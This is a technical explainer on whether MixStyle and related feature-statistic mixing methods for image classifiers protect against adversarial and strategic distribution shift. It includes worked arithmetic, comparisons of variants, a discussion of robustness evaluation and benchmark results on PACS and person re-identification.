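# Does MixStyle-type feature-statistic mixing protect against adversarial and strategic shift?

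## What MixStyle does, and three kinds of shift

MixStyle is a method for training image-processing neural networks to depend less on the look of their training pictures. Zhou, Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021), and it adds little computation. During training, it blends a few summary numbers inside the network, so that a photograph of a dog reaches the later layers with some of the colour and texture of, say, a sketch, but keeps the label "dog". Related methods blend, swap or randomly resample the same numbers, and the whole family can be called feature-statistic mixing.

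Developers adopt such methods because they want a model to keep working when a hospital buys a new scanner or a shop replaces its cameras. The same model may then be used where people try to fool it, as happens with face recognition. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that the identity-verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to trick its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. According to prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million scheme. A new camera and a wig both change the picture that reaches the model, but only the wig is chosen to cause a mistake. Experiments are needed to find out whether training that helps with the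 camera also helps with the wig, and the answer depends on what exactly the training changes.

### Domain generalisation

MixStyle comes out of research on domain generalisation, which means training a model on one or more source domains so that it works on a domain absent from training. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. For example, labelled photographs of seven kinds of object form one domain, and labelled pencil sketches of the same seven kinds form another. The developer has data from K source domains and wants a low error on a target domain whose distribution differs from all of them. In domain adaptation, the developer has some target data before fitting the model, but in domain generalisation there are none, not even unlabelled images.

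Performance can drop sharply on data from a new source. The survey cites an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for people, trained on the image collection Caltech101, scored 99.6% on that collection but 11.8% on another, LabelMe.

Researchers usually measure progress with a leave-one-domain-out test. They take a dataset with several domains, train on all but one, and report accuracy on the held-out one without further adjusting the model. Work on MixStyle most often uses PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images in seven classes, named for its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. A full evaluation trains four models, each with a different domain held out, and averages the four scores. On this test, MixStyle raised the average accuracy of a standard 18-layer network from 79.5% to 83.7%.

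A held-out domain does not change in response to the model being tested. The sketches in PACS, for example, were collected without reference to that model and stay the same however often the experiment is run. Research on domain generalisation nevertheless includes some security problems. The survey by Zhou and colleagues lists face anti-spoofing, the detection of printed photos, videos or masks held up to a face-recognition camera, alongside digit recognition and medical imaging. Researchers train on several anti-spoofing datasets and test on another. A good score on such a test could come from coping with another laboratory's recording conditions, recognising another laboratory's fakes, or both.

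### Feature statistics and image style

Zhou, Yang and colleagues designed MixStyle for convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Each grid is called a channel, and a layer's channels together make up its feature map. For a single image, a feature map with C channels of height H and width W holds C × H × W numbers.

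The feature statistics reduce each channel to two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its values over all H × W positions:

μ = (sum of the values) / HW

σ = √[(sum of the squared differences from μ) / HW]

Averaging over positions discards where a pattern occurs but keeps its overall strength and how unevenly it is present. This is roughly what a description of texture or colouring should capture.

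The evidence that these numbers carry style came from style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. Fast style-transfer networks originally used batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed over a whole batch of images. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016), in *Instance Normalization*, instead computed both separately for each image and got much better pictures. They reasoned that a stylised picture should take its contrast from the style image, so the network should discard the contrast of the image it is redrawing, which instance normalisation does directly.

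Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, tested whether contrast fully explained instance normalisation's advantage over batch normalisation. They first equalised the contrast of every training image, and most of the advantage remained. They then used an existing style-transfer network to put every training image into roughly the same style, and the advantage became much smaller. They concluded that instance normalisation removes style in general, of which contrast is one part.

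If erasing an image's feature statistics removes its style, then inserting another image's statistics should give it a new one. Huang and Belongie built this into a layer they called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. For content features x and style features y, it computes, channel by channel,

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Their example is a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel, and AdaIN gives the content image the same high average. It scales and shifts every position in the channel by the same amounts, which preserves the spatial pattern and therefore the outlines of objects. A second network, the decoder, then turns the altered features back into a picture.

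Zhou, Yang and colleagues computed the feature statistics after the first block of layers in a network trained on all four PACS domains and plotted them in two dimensions. The four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) formed well-separated clusters. PACS is a favourable test because its domains differ mainly in style. In other datasets that the survey describes, such as VLCS, the domains differ in scene and viewpoint, so there is less reason to expect each channel's mean and standard deviation to capture the change.

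### The algorithm

MixStyle uses the same arithmetic as AdaIN but omits the decoder, because it doesn't need to produce a restyled image. It is a small layer between two blocks of an ordinary network and has no parameters of its own. It processes each batch of training images as follows.

1. With probability 0.5 the layer does nothing and passes the features on unchanged. Otherwise it goes through the remaining steps.
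2. It computes μ(x) and σ(x) for every channel of every image, and normalises each channel by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
3. It shuffles the order of the batch and so assigns each image x a partner x′. If the developer knows which domain each image belongs to, half the batch can come from one domain and half from another, and the shuffle then pairs across the two halves.
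4. It draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each image from the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.1). The same λ applies to all the channels of that image.
5. It mixes the statistics of the two images:

   mixed mean = λ μ(x) + (1 − λ) μ(x′)

   mixed standard deviation = λ σ(x) + (1 − λ) σ(x′)

6. It applies the mixture to the normalised features:

   output = mixed standard deviation × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + mixed mean

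Suppose a channel has four positions, with values 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Let the partner's channel have mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and let λ be 0.75. The mixed mean is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, and the mixed standard deviation is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. Multiplying the normalised values by 2.5 and adding 5.5 gives 3, 3, 8 and 8. With λ = 0, the layer would replace the channel's statistics entirely with the partner's, as AdaIN does.

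| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 6, 6 |
| Normalised | 0 | 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| MixStyle, λ = 0.75 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3, 3, 8, 8 |
| AdaIN, λ = 0 | 10 | 4 | 6, 6, 14, 14 |

The positions keep the same ranking from low to high. Only their level and spread move towards the partner's, and the calculation uses nothing else from the partner.

A weight of 0.75 makes the arithmetic easy but is not a typical draw. Beta(0.1, 0.1) is concentrated near 0 and 1, and about four in five draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9. An active MixStyle layer therefore usually either leaves an image close to its own style or gives it nearly all of its partner's.

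MixStyle leaves the labels and the training objective unchanged. When training adjusts the network's weights, the code treats the means and standard deviations as constants and sends no gradient through them. *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), a longer paper by the same team, explains that this prevents training from erasing the effect of the mixing.

The layer belongs early in the network. In the four-block networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, mixing after the first two or three blocks worked best, and adding it after the fourth lowered accuracy below that of a network without MixStyle. They attribute the drop to the averaging step after the fourth block, which passes the channel means directly to the final classifier. The means at that stage have to encode what the object is, so mixing them also mixes information about its class.

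MixStyle is switched off at test time, so a deployed MixStyle model is an ordinary network with no random step between input and output. Any protection it offers must come from its trained weights, and an attacker who has those weights can compute gradients through the network as usual.

### Natural, adversarial and strategic shift

The data a deployed model receives can drift from its training data for different reasons, and the reason affects what a training method can do about it.

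A natural shift is a change in the data that nobody chose in order to affect the model. A new scanner in a pathology laboratory is a good example because everything else can be held fixed. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) digitised the same 323 tissue specimens on six commercial scanners. They built a predictor of a lung-cancer mutation on each of five large pretrained pathology models and compared its scores for the same specimen across scanners. The standard deviation of the score averaged between 32% and 45% of its mean, depending on the model. An extra training objective that pulled together scans of the same specimen reduced the disagreement for all five models, by 8% to 69%.

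*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites PathoROB, a benchmark of 20 such models across 34 medical centres, which still found sensitivity to variation with no biological meaning. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the scanner effect looks close to a plain offset. In a plot of the models' output features, the cloud of points for each scanner keeps its shape but moves to a different place. A change in channel means is also an offset, so this is at least the sort of shift that MixStyle imitates. The resemblance is loose, because the plot shows the output of transformers, while MixStyle acts on the early layers of convolutional networks.

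An adversarial shift is a change that someone makes to inputs in order to make the model err. In a pixel attack, the textbook example, the attacker takes an image that the model classifies correctly and alters its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, in a pattern calculated to push the model towards another answer. A style attack instead works through the feature statistics and changes colour, texture or sharpness, sometimes by a lot. Attackers outside the laboratory often use neither kind of calculation. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-webpage detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

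A strategic shift is a change in the data that happens because people alter their behaviour or inputs to get a better decision from the model. For example, a fraudster might place orders with an online shop, notice which ones get through, and shape the next ones accordingly. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a fraud-detection system, already in production, that its designers built partly for this "arms race". *Strategic Classification* (2015) points out that outsiders can often work out how a classifier behaves from its decisions, so keeping the model secret does not reliably prevent this behaviour.

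The fraudster's orders are also adversarial inputs, so strategic and adversarial shift overlap, but they differ in two ways. First, a strategic response need not cause an error. For example, a borrower who pays off debts to raise a credit score may really have become a better risk. Second, strategic shift depends on the model in use, so replacing the model changes the data again. *Performative Prediction* (2020) covers this dependence for any prediction that influences what it predicts. In real deployments, the data usually also change for outside reasons, such as seasons and new policies. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both kinds of change, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

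A model that is robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest early comparison, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. It separated datasets of unmodified images from tests that alter existing images, for instance with noise, style transfer or pixel attacks. Robustness to the altered images often carried over little or not at all to the unmodified ones. Its category of natural shift is somewhat wider than the definition above and includes ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that its makers selected because one particular network got them wrong.

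One of their results shows how a transfer claim can mislead. On two tests of consistency between neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist pixel attacks scored on average 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points above what their ordinary accuracy would predict. But the training had lowered that ordinary accuracy. Among networks of one common design, ResNet-50, the attack-trained versions scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points below the plain ones on the same two tests. The study predates MixStyle and mostly looks at transfer from artificial changes to natural ones, whereas the hope that style mixing will stop an attacker depends on transfer in the opposite direction. The result is still a reason to ask for direct evidence in either direction.

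### Attackers, attacks and robust accuracy

A robustness claim means little unless it states what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, allow the attacker to submit any valid image z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.031 allows each value to move by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated limit.

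A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but that is often enough. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Testers prefer white-box attacks because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should also withstand the others.

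The standard white-box pixel attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it central to both testing and training. PGD moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, pulls the image back inside the permitted limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats. Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. In symbols, it looks for network weights θ that solve

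minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the error on image x with label y and δ is the perturbation. At each step the attack finds a damaging perturbation for each training image, and the network then learns from the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, reached a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks they tried. MixStyle also alters its training examples, but it draws the alteration at random from other images in the batch and never searches for the one that does most harm.

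PGD can make a weak defence look strong, because it follows the network's gradients and fails when they vanish, even if damaging perturbations exist. Croce and Hein found one such model, and dividing its output scores by a constant was enough for a far more accurate assessment. They responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two improved versions of PGD, another white-box method, and a black-box method that uses no gradients. They tested it on more than 50 published models. It nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points.

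No fixed set of attacks can test every defence adequately. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. These are hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had attempted adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. A model that fails it is not robust at the stated limit, but one that passes still needs to be tested with adaptive attacks.

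## What the mathematics says about its reach

Training prepares a network most directly for the changes it includes. For MixStyle, those changes can be worked out with arithmetic, and comparing them with the changes an attacker can make shows where protection would have to come from.

### The changes MixStyle can produce

In the notation of *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023), MixStyle and its closest relatives all compute, for each channel x,

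output = γ × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β

where β is the channel's new mean and γ its new standard deviation. The methods differ in how they choose β and γ. After the first block of the 18-layer network that Zhou and colleagues trained on PACS, each image has 64 channels of 56 × 56 positions, or 200,704 numbers. MixStyle changes all of them, but only through 128 settings: a mean and a standard deviation for each channel.

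Those 128 settings cannot vary independently either, because one weight λ applies to all the channels of an image. As λ falls from 1 to 0, the statistics move in a straight line from the image's own values to its partner's. Every mixed mean and standard deviation therefore lies between those of two training inputs. If a texture is stronger in a new domain than in any training image, mixing at that layer cannot produce a texture that strong.

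Most mixtures also lie close to one end of the line, since about four in five draws of λ fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The density of Beta(0.1, 0.1) is proportional to λ^(−0.9) × (1 − λ)^(−0.9), and the total area under this curve is about 19.71. Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so the area between 0 and a small number t is roughly 10 × t^0.1. For t = 0.1 the exact area is 8.01, or 40.6% of the total. The distribution is symmetric, so about 81% of draws fall within 0.1 of either end, and 64% fall within 0.01. Since the layer is active only half the time, it gives an image a clearly intermediate style on about 9% of training passes.

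A mixing weight near zero still creates a new combination of one image's shapes and another's style. This pairing seems to provide most of the benefit. On PACS, always replacing the statistics completely raised the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' network from 79.5% to 82.1%, and mixing them instead raised it to 82.8%. Increasing the Beta parameter from 0.1 to 0.4, which makes intermediate styles more common, lowered accuracy to 81.7%. The choice of which images to mix mattered more, since accuracy was only 80.4% when every batch came from a single domain.

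### A small change outside that set

An attacker does not have to stay within any of these limits. The channel in the earlier example has values 2, 2, 6 and 6. If an attack adds 0.5 at the first and third positions and subtracts 0.5 at the second and fourth, the values become 2.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 5.5. The mean is still 4, and the standard deviation rises only from 2 to √4.25, or about 2.06.

No mixing at that layer can produce this pattern, because scaling and shifting a whole channel keeps equal values equal, and the attack has made the values in both pairs unequal.

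This could matter, for example, if a filter in the next layer multiplies the values at the four positions by +1, −1, +1 and −1 and adds the results.

| Channel | Values | Mean | Standard deviation | Filter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| MixStyle, λ = 0.75 | 3, 3, 8, 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| AdaIN, λ = 0 | 6, 6, 14, 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Attacked | 2.5, 1.5, 6.5, 5.5 | 4 | 2.06 | 2 |

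The filter's output stays at zero however often MixStyle restyles this channel, so restyling does not directly train later layers to be less sensitive to that filter. If the attack has size δ instead of 0.5, the filter's output is 4δ and the standard deviation is √(4 + δ²). At δ = 0.1, the output rises from 0 to 0.4, but the standard deviation rises only from 2 to 2.0025. A disturbance can therefore noticeably affect the next layer while barely changing the feature statistics.

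The same restriction applies to real channels, which have thousands of positions and less tidy values. Scaling and shifting can set the mean and standard deviation of a channel's 3,136 numbers, but the rest of the pattern stays fixed. *Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) points to a similar limit for natural shift, noting that methods based on channel statistics are not designed to correct differences in ground resolution, sensor bands or which objects tend to appear together.

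The example covers only one layer, and it leaves two ways for MixStyle to help. One is that mixing at an early layer can change spatial patterns in later layers. If a later filter adds two channels with different patterns, making one channel stronger changes the pattern of the sum. But these new patterns are by-products of restyling, and nothing steers them towards the ones an attacker would choose.

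Training also adjusts every weight in the network, so a network that has to recognise a dog in many styles might come to use larger shapes, which might be harder to disturb with small pixel changes. The arithmetic doesn't rule out this indirect benefit. The statistics are also relevant to pixel attacks, which shift them in experiments discussed later.

### Variants that widen the range of styles

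The simplest relative of MixStyle is pAdaIN, introduced in *Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020). With a chosen probability, it shuffles the batch and gives each image the complete statistics of its new partner, without blending, so it can produce only the end points of MixStyle's lines.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that swapping and blending let the partner dictate the direction of the change and limit its size. Their method, DSU, resamples the statistics with Gaussian noise instead:

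β = μ(x) + ε₁ × Σμ

γ = σ(x) + ε₂ × Σσ

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are standard normal draws, and Σμ and Σσ measure how much the channel's mean and standard deviation vary across the batch. Suppose the batch contains only the two images from the worked example, with means 4 and 10 and standard deviations 2 and 4. Then Σμ is 3 and Σσ is 1. The first image gets a new mean of 4 + 3ε₁, which falls outside the range from 4 to 10 in about 52% of draws. Its new standard deviation is 2 + ε₂. In about 2% of draws it is negative, which inverts the channel's pattern.

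DSU goes further than MixStyle, but its noise still depends on the variety in the batch. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Fan and colleagues that pAdaIN and DSU cannot add much diversity if all the training images come from one source and look alike. Fan and colleagues instead multiply each image's own statistics by random factors centred on 1, which needs no variation between images.

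Correlated style uncertainty (CSU), another resampling method, uses noise that is correlated across channels. In Almouradi and Aptoula's adaptation, one shared random number moves the means of all channels up or down together, and each channel also gets its own separate noise. Like DSU, this adds new combinations of means and standard deviations but no new pattern within a channel.

Other variants go beyond the mean and standard deviation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization*, point out that real feature values are far from a bell curve, so two numbers describe them poorly. Their method, EFDMix, sorts the values in both channels and blends them rank by rank:

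new value at rank i = λ × (i-th smallest value in x) + (1 − λ) × (i-th smallest value in x′)

Each result then goes back to the position that held that rank in x. Suppose the partner's values are 6, 8, 12 and 14, and λ is 0.75. The original 2, 2, 6, 6 becomes 3, 3.5, 7.5, 8 if ties are sorted from left to right. EFDMix can thus separate equal values, which MixStyle cannot. Ties are common because many networks set all negative feature values to zero. But the sorting procedure determines which tied position gets the larger value, regardless of what would harm the classifier. EFDMix also never reverses the order of values that differ, although an attack can do so.

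Batool, Lteif and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order domain generalization in magnetic resonance-based assessment of Alzheimer's disease*, keep MixStyle's formula and add a term for skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. Writing z for the normalised value at a position, they compute

output = MixStyle output + 0.3 × mixed skewness × z³ × mixed standard deviation

A second version adds a similar term with z⁴ and the mixed kurtosis, which describes how heavy the distribution's tails are. The mixed values influence the output, but it need not match them exactly. Both formulas change each position based only on its value, so equal values stay equal, but the order of unequal values can reverse. With a mixed skewness of −1, for example, the skewness formula's output reverses direction about 1.05 standard deviations from the mean. The more elaborate kurtosis version had a lower average score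 than the skewness version on each of the three outside patient groups, and on one of them it scored below the plain network.

Moment Exchange, or MoEx (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation*), differs more from the rest. By default, it computes a mean and a standard deviation across all the channels at each position and swaps these between images. The swapped numbers form two small maps in which a person can often still make out the object. Injecting a plane's maps into a cat's features therefore does change the spatial pattern, but the plane image determines what that change is.

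MoEx also differs from MixStyle in that it encourages the network to use the swapped statistics, while MixStyle trains the network to ignore them. When a cat image is given the statistics of a plane image, the training loss is 0.9 times the loss for the label "cat" plus 0.1 times the loss for "plane". On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, MoEx lowered the error of one network from 26.3% to 25.5%, but it brought no improvement without the mixed labels.

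| Method | Where the new statistics come from | Can they leave the range of the paired images? | Can equal values in a channel become unequal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixStyle | Blend of two images | No | No |
| pAdaIN | Another image | No | No |
| DSU | Independent noise, scaled to the batch | Yes | No |
| CSU | Noise correlated across channels | Yes | No |
| EFDMix | Blend of sorted values | No | Yes, as the sorting breaks ties |
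| MixStyle with skewness or kurtosis | Blend, plus a term in z³ or z⁴ | Yes | No |
| MoEx | Another image, position by position | No | Yes, following the partner's layout |

Treating parts of an image separately can also loosen the restriction. Almouradi and Aptoula estimate where each labelled object lies in an aerial photograph, compute statistics for each region, and mix them with independent weights. Water and ships in the same picture can then change style by different amounts. This adds contrasts between regions that ordinary MixStyle cannot produce, although the features within each region are still rescaled and shifted.

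### Average loss and worst-case loss

Widening the set of styles would not by itself turn MixStyle into adversarial training, because the two methods minimise different quantities. Let M(x, x′, λ) stand for image x after mixing with partner x′. For each training image x with label y, MixStyle tries to reduce

the average over random x′ and λ of L(θ, M(x, x′, λ), y)

Adversarial training tries to reduce

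the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Both then average the result over the training images. L is again the error and θ the network's weights.

The average loss can be low even when the maximum is high. Suppose 1,000 changes to an image are equally likely, and the loss is 0.01 for 999 of them and 5 for the last. The average loss is only about 0.015, but an attacker who can search the set will find the change with a loss of 5. If random training draws 50 of the changes for that image, the chance of including that one is about 5%, and even then the network gets only one corrective step from it.

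Conversely, if the maximum loss over a set is low, the average loss over that set must also be low, but this holds only within the set. The attacked channel above is outside the set MixStyle can produce at its layer, so its loss does not affect the average, however large it is. AdvBN, a later method, searches for the most damaging feature statistics, which addresses the worst case among styles but does not cover the rest of the spatial pattern.

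### How less reliance on style could help

Mixing could protect against attacks by training the network not to rely on each channel's mean and standard deviation. To a first approximation, an attack raises the loss by the sum, over all feature values, of the change in each value times the loss's sensitivity to it. Any small change to a channel can be split into a uniform shift, a rescaling, and a remainder that leaves the mean unchanged and barely affects the standard deviation. If training makes the loss insensitive to shifts and rescalings, those two parts of the change add nothing to the sum.

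There is reason to think that ordinary networks rely on feature statistics and are therefore vulnerable to attacks that change them. In the MoEx paper, Li and colleagues trained a network on only the two maps of means and standard deviations, and it still classified CIFAR-100 images much better than chance. Those maps contain some outlines as well as style, so the experiment does not isolate style. Nuriel and colleagues designed pAdaIN specifically to reduce the role of global image statistics in the hidden layers, so an attack that tints or brightens a whole picture should have less effect.

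The argument that this helps is much stronger for style attacks than for pixel attacks. Adding 0.5 to every position in the example channel is a pure shift, and a network that ignored shifts would be immune to it. Alternating +0.5 and −0.5 is all remainder, so the same network would have no protection against it. An attacker who may choose any pattern within a pixel limit can put the whole change where the network is still sensitive. Nuriel and colleagues expect their network to rely on shape or texture once the global statistics become unreliable, but fine texture may also be easy to disturb.

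According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, Zhang and Zhu found that adversarial training makes an image classifier focus more on shape and less on texture. This offers some further support. But for MixStyle's benefits to transfer, pushing a network away from style would have to make it robust. The finding doesn't establish that, because adversarial training may change many other things at the same time.

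### Guarantees for unseen domains

One can also calculate a bound on how badly a trained model might do. In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) look for the model's highest average loss on any domain within a given distance of the training domains. They measure distance in the features just before the final classifier. Roughly, the distance between two domains is how far, on average, one would have to move the first domain's features to turn them into the second's without changing any labels.

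Searching through every possible domain directly is impossible, but a known identity reduces the problem to a search around each training example. For a distance ρ, the worst-case loss equals

the minimum over c ≥ 0 of { cρ² + average over training examples of [ maximum over z of ( L(z, y) − c‖z − z₀‖² ) ] }

Here z₀ is the example's original feature vector, z is a moved version of it, and c sets the penalty for movement. For each example, the procedure searches for a move that raises the loss by more than the penalty. It then adjusts c until the average squared movement matches the allowance ρ². With 1,000 examples, this takes about a minute on a GPU.

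The allowance applies to the average distance, so the worst domain can move some examples a long way and leave others unchanged. A PGD attack with a fixed limit per image cannot do that, so the certified loss can exceed the loss under PGD. Because networks differ in the scale of their features, Mehra and colleagues compare them by dividing every distance by the distance to a reference domain. They make this domain by moving each training example to the nearest point that the network misclassifies.

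They applied the procedure to four domain-generalisation methods. Two of them, with networks trained on the cartoons and sketches of PACS and tested on its photographs, gave these results:

| Training method | Accuracy on photographs | Measured loss | Worst-case loss at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WM | 91.55% | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| WM plus worst-case training | 89.41% | 0.48 | 1.27 |
| G2DM | 89.64% | 0.45 | 11.23 |
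| G2DM plus worst-case training | 85.74% | 0.50 | 8.29 |

WM and G2DM both make the features of the training domains resemble one another. Their accuracies differ by only two percentage points, but G2DM's worst-case loss is five times WM's, a difference one could hardly have predicted from a benchmark score. Mehra and colleagues attribute WM's advantage to its training objective, which reduces the same kind of distance that the certificate uses.

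The rows with worst-case training show the effect of targeting the maximum. Mehra and colleagues generated damaging feature vectors during training, much as adversarial training generates damaging images, and added their loss to the usual objective. In the strongest setting they tried, shown here, the worst-case loss fell by about 41% for WM and 26% for G2DM, while accuracy on the photographs dropped by two to four points. On the art paintings of PACS, the same setting lowered WM's worst-case loss from 2.63 to 1.53 and raised its accuracy from 73.24% to 74.23%.

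The methods tested included CDAN, which aligns the training domains, and VREX, which tries to equalise their losses, but not MixStyle. The procedure needs only a trained network and its source data, so a developer could run it on a MixStyle model. The result would bound the loss for a given movement of the final features, but not for a given change in pixels, because a very small change to an image can move those features a long way.

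## Benchmark results under changes of style, sensor and domain

MixStyle works well when artistic style changes, but its gains are smaller and less consistent for new scanners, hospitals and viewpoints. Several recent studies also changed other parts of the system, which makes MixStyle's own effect hard to measure.

### The original experiments

The main test used PACS and ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Zhou and colleagues compared MixStyle with the plain network and with Mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel and usually blends their labels too. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

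| Held-out domain | Plain network | Mixup | MixStyle, random pairs | MixStyle, pairs from different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 77.0 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Cartoon | 75.9 | 74.9 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Photo | 96.0 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Sketch | 69.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Average | 79.5 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 83.7 |

Mixing feature statistics between images from different domains raised accuracy by 7.1 points on art paintings and 6.7 on sketches, but by only 0.1 on photographs. The network without mixing already classified 96% of the photographs correctly, probably helped by pretraining on ImageNet, so there was little room for improvement. Mixing did not reduce accuracy on new images from the training domains, which went from 99.50% to 99.56%.

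Zhou and colleagues also tested ordinary regularisation methods: blanking out patches of the image, pasting in patches from other images, dropping blocks of features, and blending hidden features as Mixup blends pixels. These methods averaged between 76.2% and 79.2%, all below the plain network, so MixStyle's advantage seems to come from changing style specifically rather than from making training harder. L2A-OT, a more computationally demanding method that trains a separate network to generate images in new styles, reached 82.8%, the same as MixStyle with random pairs.

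The pattern was similar on Digits-DG, which combines four collections of digit images that differ in font, stroke colour and background. MixStyle raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. The largest gain was on MNIST-M, where handwritten digits appear on patterned colour backgrounds (58.8% to 63.5%), and the smallest was on the plain black-and-white MNIST (95.8% to 96.5%). L2A-OT did better than MixStyle on this benchmark, averaging 78.1%.

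Person re-identification is closer to a real change of equipment. The system must match a picture of someone from one camera to pictures of the same person from other cameras. Zhou and colleagues trained on Market1501, which has images of 1,501 people from six cameras, and tested on Duke, which has 1,812 people and eight cameras. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the correct matches come near the top of the ranked results. With a ResNet-50 network, MixStyle raised mAP from 19.3 to 23.8. When they trained on Duke and tested on Market1501, it rose from 20.4 to 24.1.

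Random erasing, a standard technique in this field that covers part of each training image with noise, lowered the Market1501-to-Duke score from 19.3 to 14.3. MixStyle also helped OSNet, a network designed for re-identification, but the gain was smaller, from 25.9 to 27.2. All these scores are low. Even with MixStyle, ResNet-50's top-ranked match on Duke was the right person only 42% of the time.

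The last of the original tests used CoinRun, a video game in which a character collects coins and avoids obstacles. The agent trained on 500 levels and then played new ones at the highest difficulty. MixStyle improved its performance on the new levels and made results vary less between training runs. Adding MixStyle to IBAC-SNI, a leading method for helping game-playing agents generalise, also improved on IBAC-SNI alone.

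MixStyle helps more when labels are scarce. In their longer paper, Zhou and colleagues trained on PACS with ten labelled images per class from each source domain, and MixStyle raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 69.7%. With five labelled images per class, it raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 61.1%. Both gains are about twice the gain that random pairs brought with the full training set.

### Which layers and which pairs

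Where the mixing happens matters a great deal. Zhou and colleagues placed MixStyle after different blocks of the two ResNets, using random pairs.

| MixStyle after blocks | PACS accuracy (%) | Market1501 to Duke (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 80.1 | 22.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 81.6 | 23.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 82.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 81.7 | 20.6 |
| 1 and 4 | 76.3 | 11.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 75.6 | 10.2 |

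Applying MixStyle to the fourth block as well turned a gain of 3.3 points on PACS into a loss of 3.9, and cut the re-identification score to just over half that of the plain network. This fits the explanation that the channel means in the last block encode what the object is.

The best placement also differed between the tasks, with three blocks for PACS and two for re-identification. In a study of brain scans, Batool and colleagues applied their skewness version of MixStyle to the second and third layers of their network instead of the second alone. Their accuracy measure rose slightly on one outside group of patients, from 0.519 to 0.528, but fell on another from 0.629 to 0.450. Both studies made these comparisons on the held-out data, which a developer preparing for an unknown domain would not have. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the right layers for a new task remain unclear.

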